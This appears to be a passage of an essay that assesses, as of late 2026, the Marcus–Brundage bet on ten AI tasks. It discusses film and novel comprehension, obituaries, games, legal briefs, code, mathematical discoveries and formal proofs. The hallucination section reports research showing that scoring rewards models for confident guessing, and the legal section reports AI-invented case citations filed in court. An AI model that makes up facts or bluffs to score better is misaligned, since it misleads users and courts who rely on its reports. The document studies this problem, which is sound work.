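| 6. Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Yes | The absence of bugs |

### Films and novels

For the first task, a system has to watch a mainstream film it has never seen, without reading reviews. It must follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, answer questions about the characters' motives, and summarize the film without inventing details or spoiling it. In 2022 Marcus had asked only for an accurate account of what was going on, so a system could pass the earlier test and still fail this one.

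Google's benchmark of easy questions gives some indirect evidence about whether models can follow a film, because most of their errors on it came from misreading pictures. A film contains thousands of opportunities for such mistakes, but plots seldom depend on the exact number of mugs on a table, and the dialogue explains much of what happens. A model could therefore misread many details and still follow the story. Laughter is harder to score because people disagree about what is funny, but the judges could compare the moments a model picks with those when a preview audience laughed.

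A novel should be easier, because the model only has to read. A 100,000-word book is roughly 130,000 tokens, which leading models can take in at once. Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, but the bet ends two years earlier.

The difficulty is the requirement that models do this "reliably". Even the best models were not perfectly consistent on the text-only questions in Google's benchmark, which were far shorter than a novel. Models can also overlook things in long documents. When they write legal briefs, even the strongest sometimes leave out good arguments from earlier filings in the same case, which is the same kind of mistake as forgetting a clue from chapter 3 of a novel. The judges could settle the question fairly easily by testing a model on a novel the day it came out.

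### Why language models make things up

The next two tasks depend on avoiding hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no source. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

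*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument. The first half is about learning to predict text. A model that reads enough text learns to spell because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can learn only that a date usually comes after "was born on", and it will continue the sentence with a plausible date.

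Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this by treating the model as a judge. Suppose the judge accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. It then has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. For a model whose probabilities match its training text, they show that approximately:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

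Where there is no pattern to learn, the judge can't do well, so the writer can't either. In a simplified setting, they also show that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it indicates how many other facts the model has never seen. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear repeatedly in the training data.

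This result applies before developers train a model to answer questions. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", and the second half of the argument explains why that hasn't fully worked. Most benchmarks give an admission of ignorance the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

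| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it was wrong nearly three times as often. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51.

More generally, suppose a wrong answer costs L points and a right one earns one point. A model that is right with probability p gains from answering only if:

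p > L / (1 + L)

A model should always guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but if the penalty is three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly.

They also tried a simple remedy on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

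OpenAI concludes that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. This is compatible with Marcus's view in September 2026, when he still listed "not make stuff up" among the things that people can usually do and machines struggle with. The proof partly supports the critics, since it traces the problem to learning from next-word prediction, but it doesn't support the claim that language models will always hallucinate.

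### Obituaries

An obituary is close to the worst case for a model working from memory, because it is full of facts that may appear only once in the training data, such as the person's date of birth, parents' names and first job. Declining to supply these facts doesn't help much, because an editor wants them in the obituary.

The system therefore has to look things up, which turns the task into one of choosing good sources and copying from them faithfully. Small error rates still matter. If an obituary contains 40 checkable facts and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is:

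0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

At 99.9% accuracy per fact, the chance of getting every fact right rises to 96%. Marcus and Brundage ruled out only "obvious" hallucinations, so the judges might accept a slightly wrong date but not an invented marriage.

The obituaries also have to be well written. Marcus and Brundage described four of their ten tasks as ones that might be expected of ordinary adults, and writing obituaries is apparently one of the four. But they later specified the length and quality of obituaries in the New York Times, which few ordinary adults could manage. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) mentioned in a footnote "how poor AI agents' writing still is", but this was about mathematics papers, so it's weak evidence about obituaries. A blind comparison would be much better, with a Times writer and an AI system working from the same files and a fact-checker checking both drafts.

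### New video games

For the fourth task, a system has to master the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 is the closest test, and the best models now complete its unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people do, when the models can keep their earlier reasoning. But those games are silent puzzles on a small grid, and they wait for the player to move.

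In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished a commercial game, Pokémon Red, after about 112,000 steps spread over several months. A month later, Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Planned Obsolescence described as not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. That is a large improvement, and it shows that a model can play a long game. But both games are more than 20 years old and have many guides online, so these results don't show that a model can learn a new game.

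Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it's recent. It is a card game in which players build a deck while climbing a tower. Agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Planned Obsolescence judged the agents well below a top player with 50 hours of practice. But the bet requires only the basics, and winning more than half the runs at the lowest difficulty could reasonably count. The bigger problem is that these agents used software written specially for the game. The bet allows some tailoring, but it covers almost any new game, and developers couldn't write such software for each one.

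These results date from August, and newer models may do better. The task is probably met for games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, but it remains open for the many popular games that require quick reactions in a three-dimensional world.

### Legal briefs

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a database of court cases involving AI-invented material. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported that Charlotin had found 712 by December 2025 and was seeing five or six new ones a day. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

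The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The latest figures could still rise, since a court may take months to notice a false citation and rule on it.

These numbers are good evidence that hallucination remains a practical problem, but they don't measure what the best system can do. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Some of these people may have used a free or outdated chatbot, and evidently nobody checked the citations properly before filing. The total also leaves out briefs that AI helped write without inventing anything. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't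 track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. AI use is also growing. In one survey, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rises while the number of cases falls, the error rate is probably falling faster than the count.

The bet is about a system that has a large budget and can check its own work. Looking things up isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools that are now old and found that they hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieved documents before answering.

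Checking afterward works better, at least for invented cases. Researchers at Princeton put errors into excerpts from real briefs and asked models to find them. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives the results for GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web:

| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% |
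| Wrong case name | 97.1% |
| Real case that doesn't say what the brief claims | 84.0% |
| Inaccurate quotation | 82.6% |

The agent also found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs that lawyers wrote before language models existed. These figures don't show how often it flagged a good citation by mistake, but that matters less here because a system could replace any citation it doubted. A language model that drafts a brief and looks up every case it cites should be able to avoid inventing cases. It would be less reliable at avoiding subtler errors, and *Legal Hallucination*, the paper behind the test, reports that the agent had trouble checking page references.

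Marcus and Brundage also asked for briefs that are "cogent" and "persuasive", which is now the harder part. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has a benchmark that instructs agents the way a partner would instruct an associate. In its test of written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Either mistake could lose the client's case, even if every decision cited in the brief is real.

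### Ten thousand lines of code

The sixth task requires a system to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.

AI agents can write programs of that size. By early 2026 they had produced a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, work that would take a person weeks or months. They did this "not perfectly", in the words of Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), but better than most people expected.

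Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two such projects in more detail. Its author spent an hour or two writing instructions, then left agents to work with occasional reminders. The agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each project. One program came close to matching a large commercial product, or beat it in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low.

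The agents did so well because they could check their work. They wrote tests, ran the program, fixed whatever failed and repeated the process, so a bad early decision seldom ruined the result. LeCun's formula leaves out this kind of repair. It works best when the goal is easy to test, as with a compiler, whose output is either right or wrong on a given program. A non-expert who wants software for a small business can't supply tests like that, and may not notice a mistake for months.

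AI agents can sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete reliably. The Redwood author estimated that agents had an even chance of completing easily tested programs that would take a person between a month and several years, but could complete only much shorter ones 90% of the time. METR's results show a similar pattern on less precisely specified work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably.

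FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change to a program on whether its maintainers would accept it, a more demanding standard than most coding tests use. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The bet's task is somewhat different, because it involves writing a new program rather than changing existing software, and maintainers may reject a change for reasons other than bugs. But if only about half of the best model's changes are acceptable, it seems unlikely to write 10,000 lines without a bug.

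It is also unclear what "bug-free" means. One possible meaning is that the program passes its tests, but tests can't rule out rare failures. A program that goes wrong on one input in a thousand has this chance of passing 3,000 random tests:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A stricter meaning of "bug-free" is that the program has been proved correct. Marcus mentioned in 2022 that verification might eventually help. But a proof only shows that a program matches a precise specification, and this task starts from ordinary language. If a user asks for "recent" orders and the system lists those from the last 30 days, no proof can establish whether that's a bug.

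Taken literally, the standard is higher than the one human programmers meet. To have an even chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug, a programmer would have to average only about one bug every 14,000 lines. Marcus and Brundage included two tasks that require the abilities of human experts, and this is presumably one of them, but most experts would hesitate to promise a large program with no bugs. The judges will probably have to accept a practical version of the standard, in which skilled testers try the program for a fixed time and find nothing that contradicts the request. An AI system might meet that version by the end of 2027, particularly if it can use a million dollars' worth of computing, much of it for testing.

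## 2024: The Marcus–Brundage bet on 2027, prize-level work and formal proofs

Marcus and Brundage wrote that four of their ten tasks "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". These are evidently the last four:

7. write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
10. convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

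AI must do tasks 7 to 9 "with little or no human involvement", which makes the major mathematical results of 2026 hard to score.

### Books and screenplays

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran a blind comparison of AI and human prose for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers trained in graduate creative-writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert and lay readers, 159 in all, compared the passages in pairs. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred its passages for both style and quality.

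That is an impressive result for a page of prose, but a 100,000-word novel is more than 200 times as long. Its author has to plant details that matter hundreds of pages later and let the characters change. A turn of phrase that readers enjoy once becomes tiresome if it appears in every chapter. The models were also imitating established authors, while prize juries tend to reward an original voice. A better test would give experienced readers whole unpublished novels without telling them which ones AI had written. The organizers would also have to control how the AI novels were chosen, because an editor who picks the best of 100 has contributed a lot.

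Nonfiction may be even harder, because many prizewinning books depend on interviews and archives. Without a person doing the reporting, an AI system would have to find sources and persuade them to talk.

A screenplay is much shorter than a novel, but most people judge scripts by the films, which also reflect the work of directors and actors. The bet's judges could avoid this problem by comparing unfilmed scripts.

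No AI-written book or screenplay is publicly known to have met the required standard, so both challenges remain open. But there is little evidence, and newer models may write better than those of 2025.

### The mathematics of 2026

The evidence on discoveries is much stronger, and nearly all of it comes from mathematics. In February 2026, the First Proof project posted ten lemmas, which are theorems used to prove a larger result. Their proofs were unpublished, so models couldn't find them online. AI systems proved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) describes a stricter follow-up in which mathematicians referee the AI proofs blind.

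AI systems soon began to resolve famous mathematical problems. In May, OpenAI announced that it had resolved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and in September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

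**The Riemann hypothesis.** This conjecture of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. One consequence is a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to x, written π(x), can stray from a standard estimate, li(x). For x of at least 2,657:

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the formula guarantees an estimate within about 1.1 million of the exact count.

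Claude had already produced a partial result in August, after it was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself and failed. Anthropic reports that the model offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October, AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the argument.

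On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). He chose not to publish a version in ordinary prose, which had run past 250,000 pages.

The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. In its simplest form, the method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated zeros each time, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m. But repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one group of symmetries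 to another.

Alpöge steered the search a lot. He started it in an easier area of mathematics, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He also says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the proof. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage compared him to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf. When a commenter objected to this wording, Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, agreed that it suggested a lack of agency, adding, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement." The bet's judges would have the same difficulty, but months of guidance from an expert is more than "little or no human involvement" on any ordinary reading.

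**Matrix multiplication.** OpenAI's work on multiplying grids of numbers may come closer to meeting that condition. The textbook method needs about n³ operations for two n-by-n grids. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and on 24 November it released a proof that nothing lower is. For grids with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, these exponents give:

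| Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|
| 3 (textbook method) | 1 trillion |
| 2.371 (record in 2024) | 3 billion |
| 2.25 (proven minimum) | 1 billion |
| 2 (expected minimum) | 100 million |

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the second proof, which works by contradiction. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate argument allows.

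People did much of their work on the faster method after the AI had finished. Several researchers re-proved or extended it, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other specialists. It is less clear how much people did beforehand. The result belongs to a collection of several hundred that OpenAI released that autumn. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of them came from a single prompt, though this one may not have. The collection also contained mistakes, and a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three papers that had no Lean proof.

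**3SUM and shortest paths.** The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The best known methods had running times of about n² and n³. Researchers had long assumed that these exponents could not be lowered, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM method reduces running time by only about 1%, ignoring constant factors, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption. In a note on the write-up that month, Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof,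 and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it.

### Whether mathematics counts

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the bet's terms don't specify whether theorems count as "scientific discoveries." Brundage could argue that "Nobel-caliber" describes the level of the work, and that few discoveries in any field are harder than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus could answer that he and Brundage could have named a mathematics prize if they had wanted to include mathematics.

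"Paradigm-shifting" is also hard to judge. Mathematicians weren't surprised that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since most had assumed it for decades. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. According to Williams, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. The matrix result is less famous but more likely to have changed what experts believe, because many of them expected a different answer.

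The closest precedent in the natural sciences is AlphaFold, a deep-learning system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But people had chosen the problem and designed the system to solve it. Marcus and Brundage agreed on their terms less than three months after the prize was announced, so they presumably wanted work that AI did more independently.

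In a post on Planet Musings (2026) about AI in theoretical physics, a physicist calls the latest advances "historic and transformative" but warns that media reports almost always greatly exaggerate what AI has accomplished in the field. This is one person's account and doesn't establish a discovery at the level the bet requires.

Progress in mathematics may not carry over to laboratory science. A model can test a proof in Lean within hours and try again if it fails, whereas testing a new drug or material may take years of experiments. The Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery was important, but the bet's judges will have perhaps a few months.

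AI has come closer to meeting the discovery challenge. It has supplied the central ideas for mathematical results of the highest level, but experts guided the work on the most famous of them, and AI has made no comparable discovery in the natural sciences.

### Turning proofs into code

In Lean, a theorem is a precise statement in code, and its proof is also code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from a fixed set of rules.

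Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A mathematician might just say "clearly". A formal proof has to state that the numbers are 2m and 2n for some whole numbers m and n, and then use the distributive law:

2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

A research paper leaves out a huge number of such steps, and someone who wants to formalize it has to supply them all.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, defines 1/0 as 0, so a careless statement about fractions could be provable in Lean but mean something different on paper. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could use a definition already in Mathlib. Lean's kernel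 and four independently written kernels accepted the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it.

Task 10 originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to its setup, so he and Davis discussed a more precise version, which Marcus and Brundage added to the terms. The AI gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and has to formalize all of them. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or ones that someone could build up from those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage haven't set the page limit.

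A perfect score is hard to achieve. If a system formalizes each paper with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is p²⁰. A system that formalizes 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time, and a system would need a success rate of about 96.6% per paper to have an even chance.

The best evidence on this task comes from Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed the first proof in the 1990s. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized it in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents built on existing human work,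 including 106 files adapted from two earlier projects.

The result contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that a major part of the argument would take one to three more weeks, and they finished it that evening.

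In one way this was much harder than the bet's test, because Mathlib lacked much of the background and the agents had to build it. However, they proved several deep theorems only in the special cases the argument needed, and they sometimes switched to another approach when a planned proof failed. The judges would have to decide how closely a formal proof must follow the paper. The task is easier if any valid proof of the same theorem is enough.

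The Riemann proof is even longer, but it is weaker evidence here because it had no published proof to convert. A year before these projects, AI formalization was much smaller in scale. A timeline from Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists an AI-written Lean proof of one Erdős problem among the milestones of October 2025.

In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to formalize arbitrary proofs before 2030, which now looks cautious. The remaining question is whether a system can do this for 20 different papers without failing once. The best systems may already be able to, but formalizing one famous theorem, however difficult, isn't enough to show it.

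### A provisional tally

In December 2026, none of the ten tasks is clearly met, eight are narrowed and two still stand:

| Task | Verdict | Close call? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New films | Narrowed | No |
| 2. New novels | Narrowed | Yes, since a test on new books could settle it |
| 3. Obituaries | Narrowed | No |
| 4. New video games | Narrowed | Yes, depending on what "almost any" game includes |
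| 5. Legal briefs | Narrowed | No |
| 6. Bug-free code | Narrowed | No |
| 7. Pulitzer-caliber books | Standing | No |
| 8. Oscar-caliber screenplays | Standing | No |
| 9. Nobel-caliber discoveries | Narrowed | Yes, if mathematics counts |
| 10. Formal proofs | Narrowed | Yes, and the closest of the ten |

These verdicts could change quickly. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Williams, forecasters with exceptional records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

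Even so, Brundage is in a difficult position. If books and screenplays stay out of reach, he has to win all eight of the other tasks. With an independent 90% chance on each, his chance of winning the bet would be:

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

He would also need the judges to accept a discovery as Nobel-caliber, so the outcome of the bet could depend on whether they regard mathematics as a science.

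## Disputes over whether a challenge has been met

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten bet tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That is a fair count if a system has to do a whole task reliably. A more generous judge could count six as solved by December: those involving novels, video games, legal briefs, code, discoveries and formal proofs. That would still be two short of the eight Brundage needs.

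Scorers with no stake in the bet can also be unsure. *2025 in AI predictions* marked Marcus's forecast for the end of 2025 as correct, but added that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. Both counts are based on largely the same evidence but differ on what qualifies as success.

### An example or an ability

Marcus and Alexander began arguing about this in June 2022. Alexander had described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive system, a critic (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks it fails, a bigger system does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones. Marcus replied that his criticism had always concerned types of failure rather than individual prompts. He and Davis had sorted GPT-3's failures into types such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He said that newer models still failed in all of them and that he saw "zero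 qualitative change".

One of Davis's examples involved the then-popular trick of adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt. It failed on his first try. He asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. The output was nine months, on the grounds that someone had to bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born.

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined a test containing every reasoning problem anyone might ask a person. He asked why, if GPT-2 got 20% right and GPT-3 got 40%, some later model shouldn't get 100%. Marcus couldn't name a kind of problem that no future GPT would solve. Alexander suspected that the world model that Marcus found missing might emerge from enough simpler pattern-matching, though he put the chance at close to 50%.

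If models lack a component, they should keep failing certain kinds of question however large they become, whereas if they have a weak general ability, their errors should become rarer across the board. Results on everyday questions in words mostly support Alexander. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps few enough to beat a ten-year-old. The best models now outscore adults on Google's benchmark of easy questions, so his prediction has probably come true. Marcus can point out that the same models still have trouble with pictures.

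The argument resumed in July 2025, after Alexander won his bet about five image prompts. Marcus agreed that Alexander had won, but accused him of a "motte and bailey", meaning that he defended the modest claim that AI could now draw those five scenes while taking credit for the much bigger claim that it had mastered compositionality. Alexander answered that his post had already dealt with all of Marcus's objections except one, about training data. The post did report that GPT-4o had failed a more crowded prompt.

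Marcus was right that five prompts can't establish mastery. But he also wrote that one can rarely infer much about a mechanism from a single output, and this applies to failures too. His main counterexample was one prompt, tried four times. To measure a general ability, someone has to say which prompts the claim covers and test a fair sample of them.

### Whether the model had seen the question

Alexander hadn't addressed the objection about contamination. Marcus had stayed out of the image bet because he thought generative AI could memorize anything and developers could add training data for any problem they knew about. The five prompts had been public for three years. He also said GPT-4o did well on prompts people had already discussed and worse on new ones, which is what memorization would produce.

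Fresh variants of a public prompt can test this, but only if they are about as difficult as the original. Marcus's new prompt was much harder, with five characters and several unusual numbers of body parts or wheels. The evidence from mid-2025 looks like this:

| GPT-4o's results | About as hard as the bet | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts public since 2022 | Passed all five | No test |
| New prompts | Passed, in the examples cited | Failed |

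Memorization would make the two rows of the first column differ, and they don't. Astral Codex Ten linked to a new prompt of similar difficulty that GPT-4o got right, and Marcus himself had found another, the scientist with a basketball on a frisbee. All the failures are in the second column, where difficulty could explain them just as well. But a couple of examples can't rule out a modest effect of memorization. A proper test would use perhaps ten new prompts for each old one, with the same number of objects and relations, and give all the pictures to raters who don't know which prompts are new.

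Kambhampati's block-stacking problems with renamed terms come closer to that standard because they change the words but keep the logic the same. They showed that GPT-4 depended on familiar words and, later, that Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did not. The bet on 2027 partly avoids the problem of leaked answers by requiring unseen films and new novels. Open mathematical problems are better still because they have no known answers that could leak.

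### "Can" or "reliably"

Marcus and Brundage agreed to bet on whether AI systems "can perform" the tasks, and told the judges to consider whether each one is technically feasible. Only the novel and code tasks include the word "reliably", so a generous judge could accept one good performance on any of the others. A strict judge could object that "can" normally implies some reliability, since nobody would say that a person who follows one film in three can follow films. Marcus himself writes of things people "can (usually) do", which allows for some lapses.

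The disagreement is easier to resolve if we ask whether anyone can cheaply tell a good result from a bad one. Suppose a system succeeds in 10% of attempts and a checker never makes a mistake. After 44 independent attempts, the chance of at least one verified success is:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%

Without the checker, a user who takes the first answer gets a correct one only 10% of the time. A low success rate matters little for a mathematical discovery, because a proof that passes Lean is valid however many attempts failed before it, but it matters a great deal for a legal brief or a film summary, which takes a person nearly as long to check as to write.

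In October, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), Marcus complained that the company had disclosed nothing about its failure rate or procedure, so the results could be a step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean. It is reasonable to ask about both when judging how widely the method will apply, but a correct proof is a discovery regardless of the answers.

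### Who gets the credit for a hybrid system

Marcus regards the success of language models with code interpreters and proof checkers as a victory for his own side, and in a May post he called the trend "absolute vindication" (Marcus, 2026). In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he recalls that in 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared combining them with symbolic programs to adding electricity to a gas engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". In 2023, OpenAI gave its chatbot a Python interpreter, which lends Marcus's claim some support.

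Marcus is not the only one to use the label "neurosymbolic" for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Chollet says that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, and Scientific American describes AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for Olympiad geometry, the same way.

Marcus applies the term "hybrid" too broadly. He suspects that even GPT-4 wasn't a pure language model, because its safety guardrails probably contained symbolic filters. By that standard, almost every commercial system is a hybrid, so their success can't count against the view that hybrids are necessary.

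His reading of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same weakness. After its source code leaked, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that its core was a 3,167-line piece of classical symbolic AI with 486 branch points. According to gentic.news' *The 3,167-Line Function* (2026), that code handled tasks such as running the agent's main loop, managing rate limits and logging in to Amazon's cloud. The page is an AI-generated summary, so it's weak evidence, but if it's correct, most of the code did routine software work rather than rule-based reasoning.

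The fairest test is Marcus's 2018 proposal to combine deep learning with symbolic systems. He thought deep learning excelled at classifying what it perceives, and symbolic systems at inference and abstraction. He was right about combining them, since the combinations researchers built often work better than the network alone. He was mostly wrong about the division of labor. When Claude proves a theorem in Lean, the network finds the argument and the symbolic program checks it. On easy questions, the models are now weaker at perception than at logic.

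Some researchers don't think tool use supports Marcus's side. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Andrew Lampinen points to a 1986 chapter, in one of the founding books on neural networks, on how people use external symbols to reason formally. Most people can't multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, but they can do it on paper, where they recognize and write a few digits at each step. The symbols are on the page, so the brain doesn't need to be a symbolic machine. By 2002, Bechtel's textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* included a section on using external symbols for exact processing. *Whither Symbols?* (2025) goes further and argues that recent neural networks undermine the old arguments for symbols in the human mind.

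On this view, a model with a code interpreter is like a person with pencil and paper. Marcus's brain analogy suggests that he wanted symbols inside the system itself. But he also called deep learning one tool among many, which fits a model that calls on other programs. Better performance with tools therefore gives some support to both the 1986 chapter and the 2018 paper, and can't decide between them. Marcus did not invent the exception afterward, since in 2022 he had already limited his claim to language models that are not "hybridized with symbolic systems".

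Scoring is easier if we follow Trott, who argues in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* for saying exactly which system we mean. A language model with a calculator will probably do arithmetic better than one without, but that result describes the model and calculator together. The bet on 2027 is about "AI systems", so tools are allowed, and the count is the same whether the model or the tool gets the credit. Marcus doesn't think tools are enough in any case. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praises a hybrid that used nearly 100 times less energy than its rival, but notes that its designers built it for one purpose. He wants a system that works out what each occasion needs.

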